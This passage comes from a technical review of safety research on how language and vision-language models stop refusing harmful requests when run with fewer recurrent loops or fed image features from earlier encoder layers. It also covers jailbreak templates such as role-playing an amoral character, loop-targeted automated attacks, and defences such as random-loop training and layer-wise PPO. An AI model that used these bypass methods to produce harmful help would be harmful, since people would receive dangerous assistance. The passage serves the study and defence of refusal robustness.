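A model running few loops may produce on-topic text that never refuses but says nothing useful, and the judge can misclassify this as harmful help. The researchers therefore dropped any answer in which more than 25 percent of the three-word sequences had already appeared, or more than 2 percent of neighbouring word pairs were the same word twice. For example, "I can help I can help I can help" fails because four of its seven three-word sequences are repeats. The filter makes the main effect smaller. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, going from four loops to one reduced the refusal gap by 0.863 before filtering and by 0.694 after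 it.

They also measured safety in four ways. The first let the model write freely up to 512 tokens. A model that reasons at length may not reach an answer within that limit, so the second cut the reasoning short and scored only the answer that followed. The third trimmed each prompt's answers to the same length across loop counts, in case longer answers looked more harmful. The fourth was the comparison between a complying sentence and a fixed refusal, which needs no generated text and therefore doesn't use the judge or the filter.

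### What two loops cost

The table gives results for three Ouro models, using the first method and the filter. Maths accuracy is the share of 120 grade-school word problems that each model solved.

| Model | Loops | Maths accuracy | Coherent answers to harmful prompts | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 | 0.775 | 1.000 | 0.873 | 0.046 | 0.827 | 0.038 |
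| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 3 | 0.792 | 0.996 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.785 | 0.054 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 2 | 0.692 | 0.992 | 0.705 | 0.062 | 0.644 | 0.205 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 0.308 | 0.377 | 0.306 | 0.173 | 0.133 | 0.622 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 0.783 | 0.923 | 0.887 | 0.150 | 0.737 | 0.079 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 3 | 0.717 | 0.923 | 0.846 | 0.120 | 0.726 | 0.117 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 2 | 0.700 | 0.881 | 0.716 | 0.151 | 0.565 | 0.236 |
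| Ouro-1.4B | 1 | 0.433 | 0.585 | 0.664 | 0.400 | 0.264 | 0.270 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 0.885 | 0.050 | 0.834 | 0.035 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 3 | 0.783 | 1.000 | 0.881 | 0.065 | 0.815 | 0.038 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 2 | 0.783 | 1.000 | 0.862 | 0.061 | 0.801 | 0.054 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 0.517 | 0.962 | 0.596 | 0.133 | 0.463 | 0.344 |

With two loops instead of four, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking keeps 89 percent of its maths accuracy, and nearly all of its answers are fluent. But its harmful compliance rises from 3.8 to 20.5 percent (from 10 answers to 53), which an operator who tested only maths would miss. Dropping only the fourth loop adds just four harmful answers.

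The exact ratio is unreliable because so few answers are harmful at full depth. When Azizi and colleagues sampled the answers with some randomness, compliance rose from 6.8 to 21.0 percent, closer to a threefold increase. With a larger version of the judge, the rates were 2.7 and 16.3 percent. The two judges come from the same family, so they may make the same errors, and the study had no human ratings to compare them with. Still, an increase of this size at two loops is unlikely to come from the choice of judge or sampling method.

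After one loop, only 98 of the model's 260 answers to harmful prompts were coherent, and 62.2 percent of those gave real help. A probe on the model's state could still separate harmful from harmless prompts almost as well after one loop as after four, with an AUC of 0.967 compared with 0.986.

### The larger models lose less

Ouro-1.4B, the base version, followed a similar pattern at two loops, where its harmful compliance tripled. In Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, by contrast, halving the loops raised the number of harmful answers only from 9 to 14 out of 260, which could be chance, and barely changed maths accuracy. Its refusals weakened clearly only at one loop, where harmful compliance reached 34.4 percent and maths accuracy was down by a third. This is the study's best evidence that a fluent model can lose much of its refusal, because the one-loop figure is based on 250 coherent answers. With the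 larger judge, the figure was 20.4 percent, still about ten times the full-depth figure from the same judge.

For the base version of the larger model, Azizi and colleagues report harmful compliance only for the trimmed answers, and give no figure for four loops. The rate was 11.7 percent at three loops, 9.0 at two and 36.1 at one. With the method that cuts the reasoning short, the model's refusal gap before filtering was 0.692 to 0.695 at two, three and four loops, and 0.252 at one. So in both larger models two loops were about as safe as three. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the results suggest that an operator could halve the loops of some models with little loss of safety.

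The measurement without generated text supports the effect only in the two smaller models. Reducing the loops from four to one increased the log-probability preference for the complying sentence by 0.303 more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, and by 0.246 more in Ouro-1.4B. In Ouro-2.6B-Thinking the difference was −0.020 (95 percent interval −0.065 to 0.026), so the measurement found no effect. The measurement is also a crude guide to behaviour, since Ouro-1.4B at full depth gave the complying sentence the higher probability on 89.5 percent of harmful prompts but refused most of those prompts when generating answers.

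### Whether refusal goes first

Azizi and colleagues conclude that recurrent-depth models lose refusal before other abilities. They support this by dividing each model's scores at one loop by its scores at four. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 16 percent of its refusal gap and 40 percent of its maths accuracy, a difference of −0.237 (95 percent interval −0.430 to −0.046). The intervals for Ouro-1.4B (−0.406 to 0.017) and Ouro-2.6B-Thinking (−0.250 to 0.072) include zero. The claim therefore has clear support in only one of the three models, and most of that model's answers are broken at one loop.

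Whether refusal is lost faster than mathematical ability also depends on the task. Zhu and colleagues tested the same model on AIME 2025, a much harder mathematics competition, where it scored 46.3 percent with four loops and 25.0 percent with two. With two loops, it therefore kept 54 percent of its full-depth score, compared with 78 percent of its refusal gap. With one loop, it scored 2.2 percent on another set of olympiad problems, down from 71.6 percent. The two studies used different settings, but the gap between easy and hard problems is too wide for that to explain. As loops are removed, the model loses refusal faster than grade-school arithmetic but more slowly than competition mathematics. The danger of a two-loop model would depend on whether the harmful task needs much reasoning, and many do not.

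By contrast, the difference between recognising harm and refusing is large in all three models. After one loop, every probe's margin above chance was at least 95 percent of its full-depth value, while the refusal gap was between 16 and 56 percent of its full-depth value.

### What the early loops lack

Azizi and colleagues propose that the first loop records that a request is harmful, but the refusal direction takes more loops to settle. They computed the direction after each loop and compared it with the direction after the fourth.

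| Model | Probe AUC after one loop | Cosine with final refusal direction, one loop | Two loops | Three loops | Refusal gap kept at one loop | At two loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.960 | 0.412 | 0.801 | 0.982 | 36% | 77% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.967 | 0.486 | 0.910 | 0.989 | 16% | 78% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.982 | 0.842 | 0.965 | 0.996 | 56% | 96% |

The angle between the first-loop and final directions matters because the same output head reads the state after every loop. If the head responds to the final direction, one unit of signal along the first-loop direction in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking counts as only 0.486 units. Probes avoid this problem because researchers fit a new one to each loop, so each can use whatever direction works there.

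The larger model fits this account well, as its direction settles earliest and it keeps the most refusal. The two smaller models do not, because Ouro-1.4B has the lower cosine after one loop but keeps more of its refusal gap. The account also explains the results after two loops less well than those after one. After two loops, the direction in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking has a cosine of 0.910 with its final form, yet harmful compliance is five times as high as at full depth. The state may point in nearly the right direction but not extend far enough along it, or something else may also be missing.

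Azizi and colleagues used two edits to test the direction's causal effect. Removing it from Ouro-1.4B at full depth cut refusals of harmful prompts from 95 to 13 percent and raised harmful compliance from 5 to 85 percent. The same edit had much less effect on the other two models, cutting refusals from 98 to 75 percent in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and from 95 to 89 percent in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Most of their refusals therefore do not depend on this direction.

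The second edit added the direction back at one loop. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 32 to 91 percent and refusals of harmless ones from 49 to 69 percent. The refusal gap went from −0.17 to 0.22, compared with −0.05 for a random vector of the same length. In the other two models, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose by similar amounts, so the gap grew by only 0.05 and 0.02.

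The strongest evidence that refusal requires the direction comes from Ouro-1.4B, and the only evidence that restoring it helps selectively comes from Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. No single model passes both tests convincingly. The direction is clearly involved in refusal, but an unsettled direction only partly explains what a model loses when it runs fewer loops.

Zhu and colleagues had suggested a different explanation, that Ouro-1.4B answers unsafely when it has difficulty telling harmful requests from harmless ones. They plotted its states for 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions along the directions in which the states varied most. The two groups moved apart as the loops increased, and most of the questions that got unsafe answers lay near the boundary. The probe results count against this explanation, since the information about harmfulness is nearly complete after one loop. The two findings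 can both be true if the first loop records harmfulness as a small difference that a probe can detect but the plot hardly shows. Later loops could then amplify the difference until it affects the answer, much as safety training appears to widen the angle between harmful and harmless states in conventional models.

### Letting the model or a router choose the loop count

Ouro's exit gate gives harmful and harmless requests nearly the same number of loops. At the setting where the gate exits most readily, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking ran an average of 2.44 loops on harmful prompts and 2.40 on harmless ones, and the difference never exceeded 0.06 loops in any of the three models. This is because in the final training stage, Zhu and colleagues trained the gate to continue when another loop would improve the prediction of the next token, whatever the subject. A gate could learn to respond to safety if its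 training included safety, as Li and Harris's router did in a conventional model.

Huginn's stopping rule may behave differently. It stops the model when another loop barely changes the predicted probabilities, and Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn ran about 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. However, those were exam questions about ethics, and Azizi and colleagues tested the exit rules only on Ouro.

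The gate helped one model, even though it did not favour harmful prompts. At its earliest-exit setting, it used 46 percent of Ouro-1.4B's full computation and gave a refusal gap of 0.703 before filtering. A fixed loop count with the same average computation would give about 0.466, and all four loops gave 0.712. The gate therefore recovered nearly all of the loss in Ouro-1.4B, although Azizi and colleagues present exit rules as a repair that fails. In the two Thinking models, the gate was no better than a fixed count.

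They also simulated a router that picks a loop count for each prompt. When given the outcome of every answer in advance, the router reached a refusal gap of 0.896 on Ouro-1.4B using 1.5 loops on average, better than the full model. This overstates what a router could achieve, because it gets up to four attempts at each prompt and keeps a successful one. A more realistic router, which used one loop count for all harmful prompts and another for all harmless ones, did little better than a fixed count on Ouro-1.4B. Azizi and colleagues conclude that allocating loops better cannot solve the problem.

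That conclusion depends on a test set in which more than half of the prompts are harmful. Suppose Ouro-1.4B-Thinking ran four loops on harmful prompts and two on harmless ones. From the rates in the first table, its refusal gap would be 0.873 − 0.062 = 0.811, close to the full-depth 0.827, and harmful compliance would stay at 3.8 percent. This would take an average of 3.1 loops on the test set, which saves little, but only 2.02 if one request in a hundred were harmful. A real router would have to classify prompts as harmful or harmless, perhaps with a probe after the first loop, and would miss some harmful ones. Still, choosing the number of loops per prompt looks more promising for ordinary traffic than the simulation suggests.

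Ouro and Huginn also allow self-speculative decoding, in which the model drafts tokens with few loops and checks them with more. If the check is exact, this saves time without the risk of simply running fewer loops.

### Training at random loop counts

Azizi and colleagues attribute the loss to safety training that supervises only the last loop. This is partly guesswork for the released Ouro models, because Zhu and colleagues scored the predictions after every loop during pre-training, and the 8.3 million examples in their final fine-tuning covered maths, code, science and chat, with no separate safety set. Ouro may have learned to refuse from examples scattered through its other training data.

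The proposed remedy can be tested directly. Azizi and colleagues trained small sets of add-on weights for Ouro-1.4B, using 1,200 harmful prompts paired with refusals, 600 general instructions and 600 maths problems. If $\ell^{(r)}$ is the loss on the model's output after $r$ loops, the standard objective and the new one are:

$$L_{\text{final}} = \ell^{(4)}, \qquad L_{\text{random}} = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \{1,2,3,4\}}\big[\ell^{(r)}\big]$$

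Random-loop training picks one of the four loop counts for each example. A third version weights the loops by the exit gate's probabilities.

| Training | Loops | Harmful compliance | Harmless prompts refused | Refusal gap | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 1 | 0.270 | 0.400 | 0.264 | 0.433 |
| Final loop | 1 | 0.009 | 0.865 | 0.118 | 0.317 |
| Exit-gate weights | 1 | 0.009 | 0.926 | 0.066 | 0.317 |
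| Random loop | 1 | 0.008 | 0.585 | 0.399 | 0.300 |
| None (released model) | 2 | 0.236 | 0.151 | 0.565 | 0.700 |
| Final loop | 2 | 0.012 | 0.449 | 0.539 | 0.617 |
| Exit-gate weights | 2 | 0.012 | 0.373 | 0.612 | 0.675 |
| Random loop | 2 | 0.012 | 0.275 | 0.701 | 0.667 |
| None (released model) | 4 | 0.079 | 0.150 | 0.737 | 0.783 |
| Final loop | 4 | 0.004 | 0.236 | 0.741 | 0.800 |
| Exit-gate weights | 4 | 0.012 | 0.236 | 0.737 | 0.842 |
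| Random loop | 4 | 0.015 | 0.176 | 0.797 | 0.783 |

All three kinds of training, including the standard kind, nearly eliminated harmful compliance at every loop count. So safety training at the last loop carried over to earlier loops, but as a tendency to refuse almost anything. At one loop, the model with final-loop training refused 86.5 percent of harmless prompts. Random-loop training reduced this to 58.5 percent, which is still too high for a good assistant.

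The advantage of random-loop training is less certain at two loops, the setting an operator might choose. Azizi and colleagues repeated the final-loop and random-loop training with three random seeds. At one loop, the refusal gap averaged 0.066 after final-loop training and 0.430 after random-loop training, and the ranges did not overlap. At two loops, the averages were 0.614 and 0.693, and the ranges overlapped. Maths accuracy at full depth averaged 0.750 after random-loop training, against 0.783 for the released model. Any loss of accuracy is therefore small, about four problems out of 120.

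### Huginn as a second case

The released Huginn model refuses harmful prompts too rarely to show much of a drop in refusals. At 32 loops, it helped with 45.5 percent of harmful prompts, and only a third of its answers to those prompts were coherent. Azizi and colleagues therefore gave it safety training.

| Loops | Final-loop training: harmful compliance | Refusal gap | Random-loop training: harmful compliance | Refusal gap |
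|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.194 | −0.194 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.194 | 0.453 | 0.040 | 0.379 |
| 8 | 0.040 | 0.523 | 0.027 | 0.458 |
| 16 | 0.031 | 0.568 | 0.023 | 0.531 |
| 32 | 0.031 | 0.570 | 0.019 | 0.532 |

With final-loop training, harmful compliance was six times as high at four loops as at the full 32, which the researchers count as a replication. But it had hardly risen at eight loops, and few operators would run Huginn at four, because the model loses much of its ability there. Geiping and colleagues found that the released model did no better than guessing on MMLU at four loops, and that its score on a test of everyday reasoning fell from 65 to 36 percent.

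In Huginn, random-loop training kept harmful compliance at or below 4 percent at every loop count. With four or more loops, however, it gave a smaller refusal gap than final-loop training, the reverse of the result in Ouro. This is probably because the model refused more harmless prompts. At one loop, it refused harmful and harmless prompts at almost the same rate.

### Independent tests and jailbreaks

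Zhu and colleagues measured safety by loop count when they released Ouro, although Azizi and colleagues write that no earlier work had done so. Zhu's group gave both sizes of Ouro 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4o as judge, and found that harmfulness fell as the loops increased from one to eight. Safety kept improving beyond the four loops used in training, while scores on most knowledge tests slipped. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* also found that Ouro gives fewer harmful answers to plain harmful requests when it runs more loops. Three groups have now found this using different prompts and judges, so the result looks solid for plain requests in Ouro.

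The effect of loop count on jailbreaks depends on the attack. Azizi and colleagues found that fixed templates worked better at low loop counts. Asking Ouro-2.6B-Thinking to answer as a character without morals raised harmful compliance from 8.0 to 71.7 percent at four loops, and from 44.7 to 83.0 percent at one loop. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* used automated attacks that search for a prompt that works against a particular loop count, and found that success could rise with more loops. After standard safety training, Ouro-1.4B was fairly resistant at two loops and much less so at three and four. Ouro-2.6B was weakest at three. An attack built against one loop count often worked at another, so changing the count is not a defence.

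The same paper tested LoopDPO, a method similar to random-loop training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to favour the better of two responses, and LoopDPO averages the DPO loss over all four loop counts. LoopDPO did not improve on ordinary DPO. Averaged over all attacks and loop counts, attacks on Ouro-1.4B succeeded 21.9 percent of the time with LoopDPO and 21.1 percent with ordinary DPO. For Ouro-2.6B, the rates were 45.2 and 44.9 percent.

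Azizi and colleagues' results are similar, despite the apparent contradiction. Compared with final-loop training, random-loop training made Ouro refuse fewer harmless prompts but did not further reduce its harmful compliance. Under the immoral-character template, harmful compliance at the worst loop count was 23.3 percent after random-loop training and 15.5 percent after final-loop training. Spreading the loss over loop counts seems to help a model tell harmful from harmless requests when it runs few loops, without making it more resistant to attack.

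A more elaborate method, SafeBridge, cut the average attack success rate to 4.6 percent in the smaller model and 9.9 percent in the larger. It gives loops two to four a few adjustable weights of their own, passes the state after the second loop directly to later loops, and trains on responses labeled safe or unsafe. The training emphasizes whichever loop count is performing worst. The resulting models refused harmless prompts somewhat more often than the released models at some loop counts.

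Running more loops may also make undesirable behaviour harder to detect from a model's written reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) found this effect on some tasks in stress tests, but found no evidence that looped models are generally harder to monitor than conventional models of similar size or depth.

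## Vision-language models that take image features from an earlier layer

The shortened models described so far leave out layers of the language model. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, also has layers in its image encoder. A developer can take image features from an earlier encoder layer and still run the full language model. The model then stops refusing some requests, even though the encoder never receives the user's words.

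### From picture to language model

According to *DeepInsert* (2025), models that take pictures, sound or video generally have three parts: a pretrained language model, a frozen encoder for the other medium, and a small trained module that converts the encoder's output into the language model's input format. LLaVA-1.5, the open model in most of the experiments below, combines a 24-layer CLIP image encoder with Vicuna-7B, a 32-layer language model. The encoder divides a picture into 576 patches and produces one vector for each. A two-layer network called the projection converts each of these into a vector the size of a word embedding, and the language model processes the converted vectors together with the user's request.

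If $E_\ell$ is the encoder up to layer $\ell$, $P$ the projection, $x$ the picture and $t$ the text, the reply is

$$y = \mathrm{LM}\big(P(E_\ell(x)),\, t\big)$$

LLaVA-1.5 uses $\ell = 23$, the penultimate layer. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions by comparing one summary vector per picture with one per caption. The picture's summary comes from a single position in the last layer, so CLIP's training never used that layer's outputs for the individual patches. LLaVA's developers found that the penultimate layer gave slightly better answers to science questions than the last layer, and suggested that it keeps more local detail. They trained the projection and the language model on the penultimate layer's output alone.

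One reason to stop an encoder early is to save computation. Samsung Research's *T-GEMS* starts from the observation that CLIP runs every layer on every picture, however simple. But in LLaVA-1.5, dropping half the encoder would save only about 2 percent of the computation on the image patches, because the encoder has about 0.3 billion parameters and the language model about 7 billion. The language model also has to run again for each new token of the reply, which is why Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *FREE*, put their early exits in the language model. Accuracy is a likelier reason to use earlier encoder layers, since they hold visual detail that the later ones discard.

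### Changing only the encoder layer

In *Unfair Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) paired harmful requests with harmless pictures and changed only which encoder layer feeds the projection. The rest of the model can stay the same because every encoder layer outputs vectors of the same size. Their expanded version, presented at ICML 2025, covers LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision.

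The experiments used three test sets. The first, a set of custom prompts, pairs each of ten requests about weapons, drugs and sexual harassment with ten unrelated pictures, such as a television or a zoo. The requests come from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. The second set, AdvBench-COCO, pairs other AdvBench requests with everyday photographs. The third consists of red-team requests from the JailBreakV-28K benchmark.

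Bachu and colleagues scored the replies in three ways. Attack success is the share of replies that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labels unsafe. The toxicity score comes from Perspective API, a tool for rating offensive text. The reward, where higher is better, comes from a small model trained on people's preferences between pairs of replies. The table gives averages for LLaVA-1.5 before any further training. It also gives ratings by three volunteers and accuracy on VQA-v2, a test of questions about pictures.

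| Measure | Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–16 | Layers 17–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, custom prompts | 75.38% | 70.00% | 48.50% |
| Attack success, AdvBench-COCO | 83.33% | 53.53% | 51.20% |
| Attack success, red-team requests | 53.79% | 49.33% | 48.62% |
| Toxicity, custom prompts | 8.24 | 12.90 | 11.00 |
| Reward, custom prompts | 0.57 | −0.34 | −0.52 |
| Harmful according to volunteers, custom prompts | 29.54% | 55.10% | 66.00% |
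| Harmful according to volunteers, AdvBench-COCO | 39.70% | 83.33% | 64.38% |
| Accuracy on questions about pictures | 24.80% | 47.25% | 74.14% |

Bachu and colleagues plot a result for each layer but give no number for the success rate at the default layer, and their average for layers 17–24 combines that layer with seven others. They do show individual requests that LLaVA-1.5 refused at the default layer and answered at layers 9 and 15. These examples show that the choice of encoder layer can turn a refusal into an answer, but not how often it does.

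The rate of harmful answers may already be high at the default layer. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5 in its normal configuration on a similar collection of red-team requests, each paired with a generated picture related to the request, and the model gave harmful answers to 39.3 percent. The two studies are only loosely comparable because the pictures and judges differed from those of Bachu and colleagues. Even so, much of the 48.62 percent for red-team requests at layers 17–24 may not result from leaving the default layer.

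### Which layers give the most harmful answers

The early layers rank clearly last for safety on two of the three test sets by Llama Guard's labels, but they rank first by the volunteers' ratings and by the rewards. One pair of replies to a request for bomb-making instructions helps explain the difference. LLaVA-1.5 only said that it could do what the user asked when it used layer 7, but it began to list materials when it used layer 17. Llama Guard labelled both replies unsafe, while the reward model gave the first 0.167 and the second −1.33.

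Bachu and colleagues also report that replies based on early layers were sometimes incomplete or incoherent. A classifier that checks for agreement with a harmful request will count such a reply as a success, though a person may see nothing harmful in it. Pruned language models present a similar problem, because their garbled answers can look like safety failures.

The accuracy figures fit this explanation but do not prove it. 24.80 percent is very low for a test in which many questions have a yes-or-no answer, so LLaVA-1.5 can make little use of a picture from its early encoder layers. But a request for instructions on making a weapon doesn't depend on the picture, so a model that cannot interpret it might still write good instructions. The incoherent replies and the volunteers' ratings are better evidence that such a model often doesn't.

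The human ratings come from a small sample. Each volunteer rated 200 replies, spread over three groups of layers, two test sets, and models with and without further training. If the replies were divided evenly, each figure is based on about 17 of them. The volunteers did not know which model or layer produced a reply, and they agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement.

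The attack success rates from Llama Guard depend on how the researchers applied it. In the first version of the paper, the rates on the custom prompts were 50.0, 46.6 and 21.4 percent for the early, middle and late layers, about 25 percentage points lower than in the later version. The toxicity scores are the same in both versions, which suggests that Bachu and colleagues scored the same replies again with a different version or setting of Llama Guard. In both versions the early layers have the highest rate and the late layers the lowest, but the volunteers' ratings contradict that order. The experiment is good evidence that changing the encoder layer can remove refusals, but weak evidence that the earliest layers are the most dangerous to use.

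### All the refusal layers still run

Stopping LLaVA-1.5's image encoder at layer 8 changes only the 576 image vectors passed to its language model, Vicuna. All 32 of Vicuna's layers still run, with the same weights. In contrast, when a system stops a 32-layer language model at layer 16, the upper layers cannot contribute to a refusal.

The projection was trained on features from layer 23. Suppose the first number in a patch vector indicates an animal at layer 23 but brightness at layer 8. Given features from layer 8, the projection would turn a bright patch into a vector that represents an animal to the language model. Real features are much less tidy, but the projection similarly produces vectors that rarely or never occurred in training. The words of the request come after the image vectors, and attention mixes information from the picture into the states that determine whether the model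 refuses. Bachu and colleagues attribute the lost refusals to this mismatch, because safety training covered one region of the input space and the new vectors put the prompt in another.

They also describe the effect as an uneven distribution of "harmful information" across the encoder's layers, which is misleading. The pictures showed things like a city skyline and a sunflower, and the encoder never processed the harmful text, so layer 8 can't hold information about the request. All the harmful content reaches the language model through the text, and the choice of encoder layer affects only how the language model responds to it.

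*EVA* (2026) gives some independent evidence that the refusal mechanism is in the language model. Its method makes a model safer by editing the weights of one layer. In two vision-language models, the best layer to edit was the same as in the underlying language model. This was layer 8 of the language model for both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, and layer 9 for InternVL3.5-8B and its language model.

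### Recognition without refusal

Adding a picture to a harmful request might weaken refusals by keeping the model from recognizing the harm, or by disrupting its response to harm it still recognizes. Wei, Li and colleagues tested these two possibilities in LLaVA-1.5 and two other models, using each model's default encoder layers. On one set of requests, adding even a blank picture raised LLaVA-1.5's rate of harmful answers by 28 percent.

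In the middle and late layers, probes trained on the language model's states could almost perfectly distinguish harmless prompts, harmful prompts that it refused and harmful prompts that it answered. If the image had hidden the harm, the states for the answered harmful prompts should have resembled those for harmless ones. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about danger or illegality. The model seems to have recognised the harm and answered anyway, as text-only models do under some jailbreaks.

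To test the cause, Wei, Li and colleagues computed the difference-of-means direction from refused to answered prompts, as a unit vector $d$, and measured how far the picture moved each state along it:

$$s = (h_{\text{with picture}} - h_{\text{text only}}) \cdot d$$

The method subtracted the component along $d$ from the state when that component made up a large enough part of the total movement. On harmful requests with related pictures, this lowered LLaVA-1.5's rate of harmful answers from 77.3 to 12.2 percent without changing its score on a science test. Adding movement along $d$ instead led to answers for between 67.7 and 80.1 percent of previously refused prompts.

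Features from an early encoder layer could push the language model's states in the same direction, which researchers could check by measuring $s$ for each encoder layer. But the effect depends on more than how unfamiliar the input is. Wei, Li and colleagues found that pictures of pure noise moved the states less along $d$ than recognisable harmful pictures did, and led to fewer harmful answers. Noise is unusual input, but it still passes through the whole encoder and reaches the projection in the usual format, whereas early-layer features have the wrong format whatever the picture shows.

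A more direct test of the mismatch would retrain only the projection on layer 8 features and harmless captions, leaving the language model unchanged. If refusals returned, the unfamiliar format would be the likely cause of their loss. If they didn't, the language model would need safety training with those features.

### Layer-wise PPO

Bachu and colleagues trained the language model directly on the unfamiliar features. Their method, layer-wise PPO, adapts proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that makes tokens more likely if they led to a better score than expected. The objective, which training maximises, is

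$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(r_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-c,\, 1+c)\,A_t\big)\Big], \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $a_t$ is the token chosen, $s_t$ is all the input the model had when choosing it, and the advantage $A_t$ measures how much better than expected the choice was. The clip limits the incentive to change a token's probability in one update. With $c = 0.2$ and an advantage of 1, making a token 1.5 times as likely raises the objective no more than making it 1.2 times as likely. The only change from ordinary PPO is in $s_t$, which contains image features from the chosen encoder layer instead of the default one.

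The researchers froze the encoder and trained a small set of add-on weights in the language model. They used red-team requests with harmless pictures and a reward model based on GPT-2. The table averages the results over the three groups of encoder layers in LLaVA-1.5.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, custom prompts | 64.62% | 37.96% |
| Attack success, AdvBench-COCO | 62.68% | 42.42% |
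| Attack success, red-team requests | 50.58% | 10.50% |
| Harmful according to volunteers, custom prompts | 50.21% | 16.74% |
| Accuracy on questions about pictures | 48.73% | 48.23% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 4.7% | 4.0% |

The training helped, according to both the classifier and the volunteers. It also worked better than supervised fine-tuning on the same data, which lowered attack success on the custom prompts only to 55.14 percent. The red-team collection used for training draws partly on AdvBench, the source of two of the test sets, so some test requests may have resembled training requests. But those two sets improved the least, so overlap probably doesn't explain the gains.

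The average accuracy is a weak check on usefulness, because accuracy was already low at the early layers. The small fall at layers 17–24, from 74.14 to 73.32 percent, is more informative. Some of the new replies were not proper refusals. When asked for bomb-making instructions with features from layer 9, the trained model apologised and wrote that it wasn't sure what the user was asking. This reply is safe, but it doesn't suggest that the model's normal way of refusing has returned.

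Each round of training covers one encoder layer, whereas training a recurrent-depth model at random loop counts prepares it for several depths at once. A product that chose the encoder layer for each image would have to switch between sets of add-on weights. Bachu and colleagues leave training for several layers together to later work and warn that it could weaken the protection at individual layers.

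### What the improvement bound guarantees

Bachu and colleagues write that layer-wise PPO ensures a reduction in the vulnerability. They rely on a theorem from earlier work on reinforcement learning, which compares the expected total reward $J$ of an old policy $\pi$ and a new one $\pi'$. (A policy here is the language model's rule for choosing tokens.)

$$J(\pi') \ \ge\ J(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\,A(s,a)\right] - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D^2$$

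The middle term estimates the improvement using replies sampled from the old policy. The last term penalizes moving too far from that policy. $D$ is the largest share of probability that the update shifts between tokens in any context, $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage, and $\gamma$, which is below 1, discounts later rewards. If the estimated improvement exceeds the penalty, the expected reward must rise.

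This condition is very strict. The estimated improvement can't exceed $2DA_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so it can outweigh the penalty only if $D < (1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the theorem can guarantee an improvement only if the update shifts less than about 0.5% of the probability in every context. Changing the opening of a reply from "Sure" to "I cannot" may mean shifting most of the probability, which would take many such updates. PPO's clip discourages large changes but does not enforce this limit, and training has to estimate the advantages from a finite number of replies.

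The guarantee is also about reward rather than safety. Bachu and colleagues define the vulnerability as the gap between the expected rewards of the best possible policy and the current one, so a higher reward reduces it by definition. But in LLaVA-1.5, the early layers had the highest rewards and the highest attack success on the custom prompts. Training then raised their average reward only from 0.57 to 0.62, while attack success fell from 75.38 to 45.15 percent. The theorem also gives no final level of safety and does not cover encoder layers left out of the training. The measured results are much better evidence for the method than the theorem.

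### Newer models and combined layers

LLaVA-1.5 is an old model, and only its language model had safety training. Llama 3.2 Vision also had safety training with pictures, and its refusals held up much better. In the first version of the study, its average attack success rate was 13.7 percent for encoder layers 1–10, 0.4 percent for layers 11–20 and 1.3 percent for layers 21–32. A few layers account for most of the 13.7 percent average, and the worst reached 58 percent. In one reply that the researchers present as harmful, the model was given features from layer 5 and mistook a picture of a television for a photograph of the illegal item named in the request. The language model apparently couldn't interpret the picture and took its description from the text.

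Many newer models also refuse reliably when a harmless picture accompanies a harmful request. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models, with and without an unrelated harmless picture. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1.3 percent of the requests alone and to none of those with a picture, and most of the other models also had low rates in both conditions. The study used each model's normal encoder layer, so the results don't show the effect of using an earlier one. But these models would be better than LLaVA-1.5 for repeating the layer-change experiment, because they would give few harmful answers without the change.

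Some models now combine features from several encoder layers by design. Bachu and colleagues point to Dense Connector, which feeds features from multiple layers to the language model to improve its reasoning about pictures, and warn that the wider range of inputs makes safety training harder. If the unfamiliar-input explanation is right, a model whose safety training used the combined features should handle them like any other familiar input. Llama 3.2 Vision, which combines several encoder layers as standard, does refuse requests in its normal configuration. The risk would be greater when a developer adds the extra layers to a finished model and then trains it only on ordinary questions about pictures. That training rewards accuracy, so accuracy would recover, but refusals might not. No published study seems to have measured refusals before and after such a change.

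## Language models used as encoders for search and image generation

Search engines and image generators often use a language model only as an encoder. The model turns the user's words into vectors and writes no text, so it never reaches the point where a chat model would refuse. Another program then compares these vectors with those of stored documents or uses them to generate an image.

### How a chat model becomes a retriever

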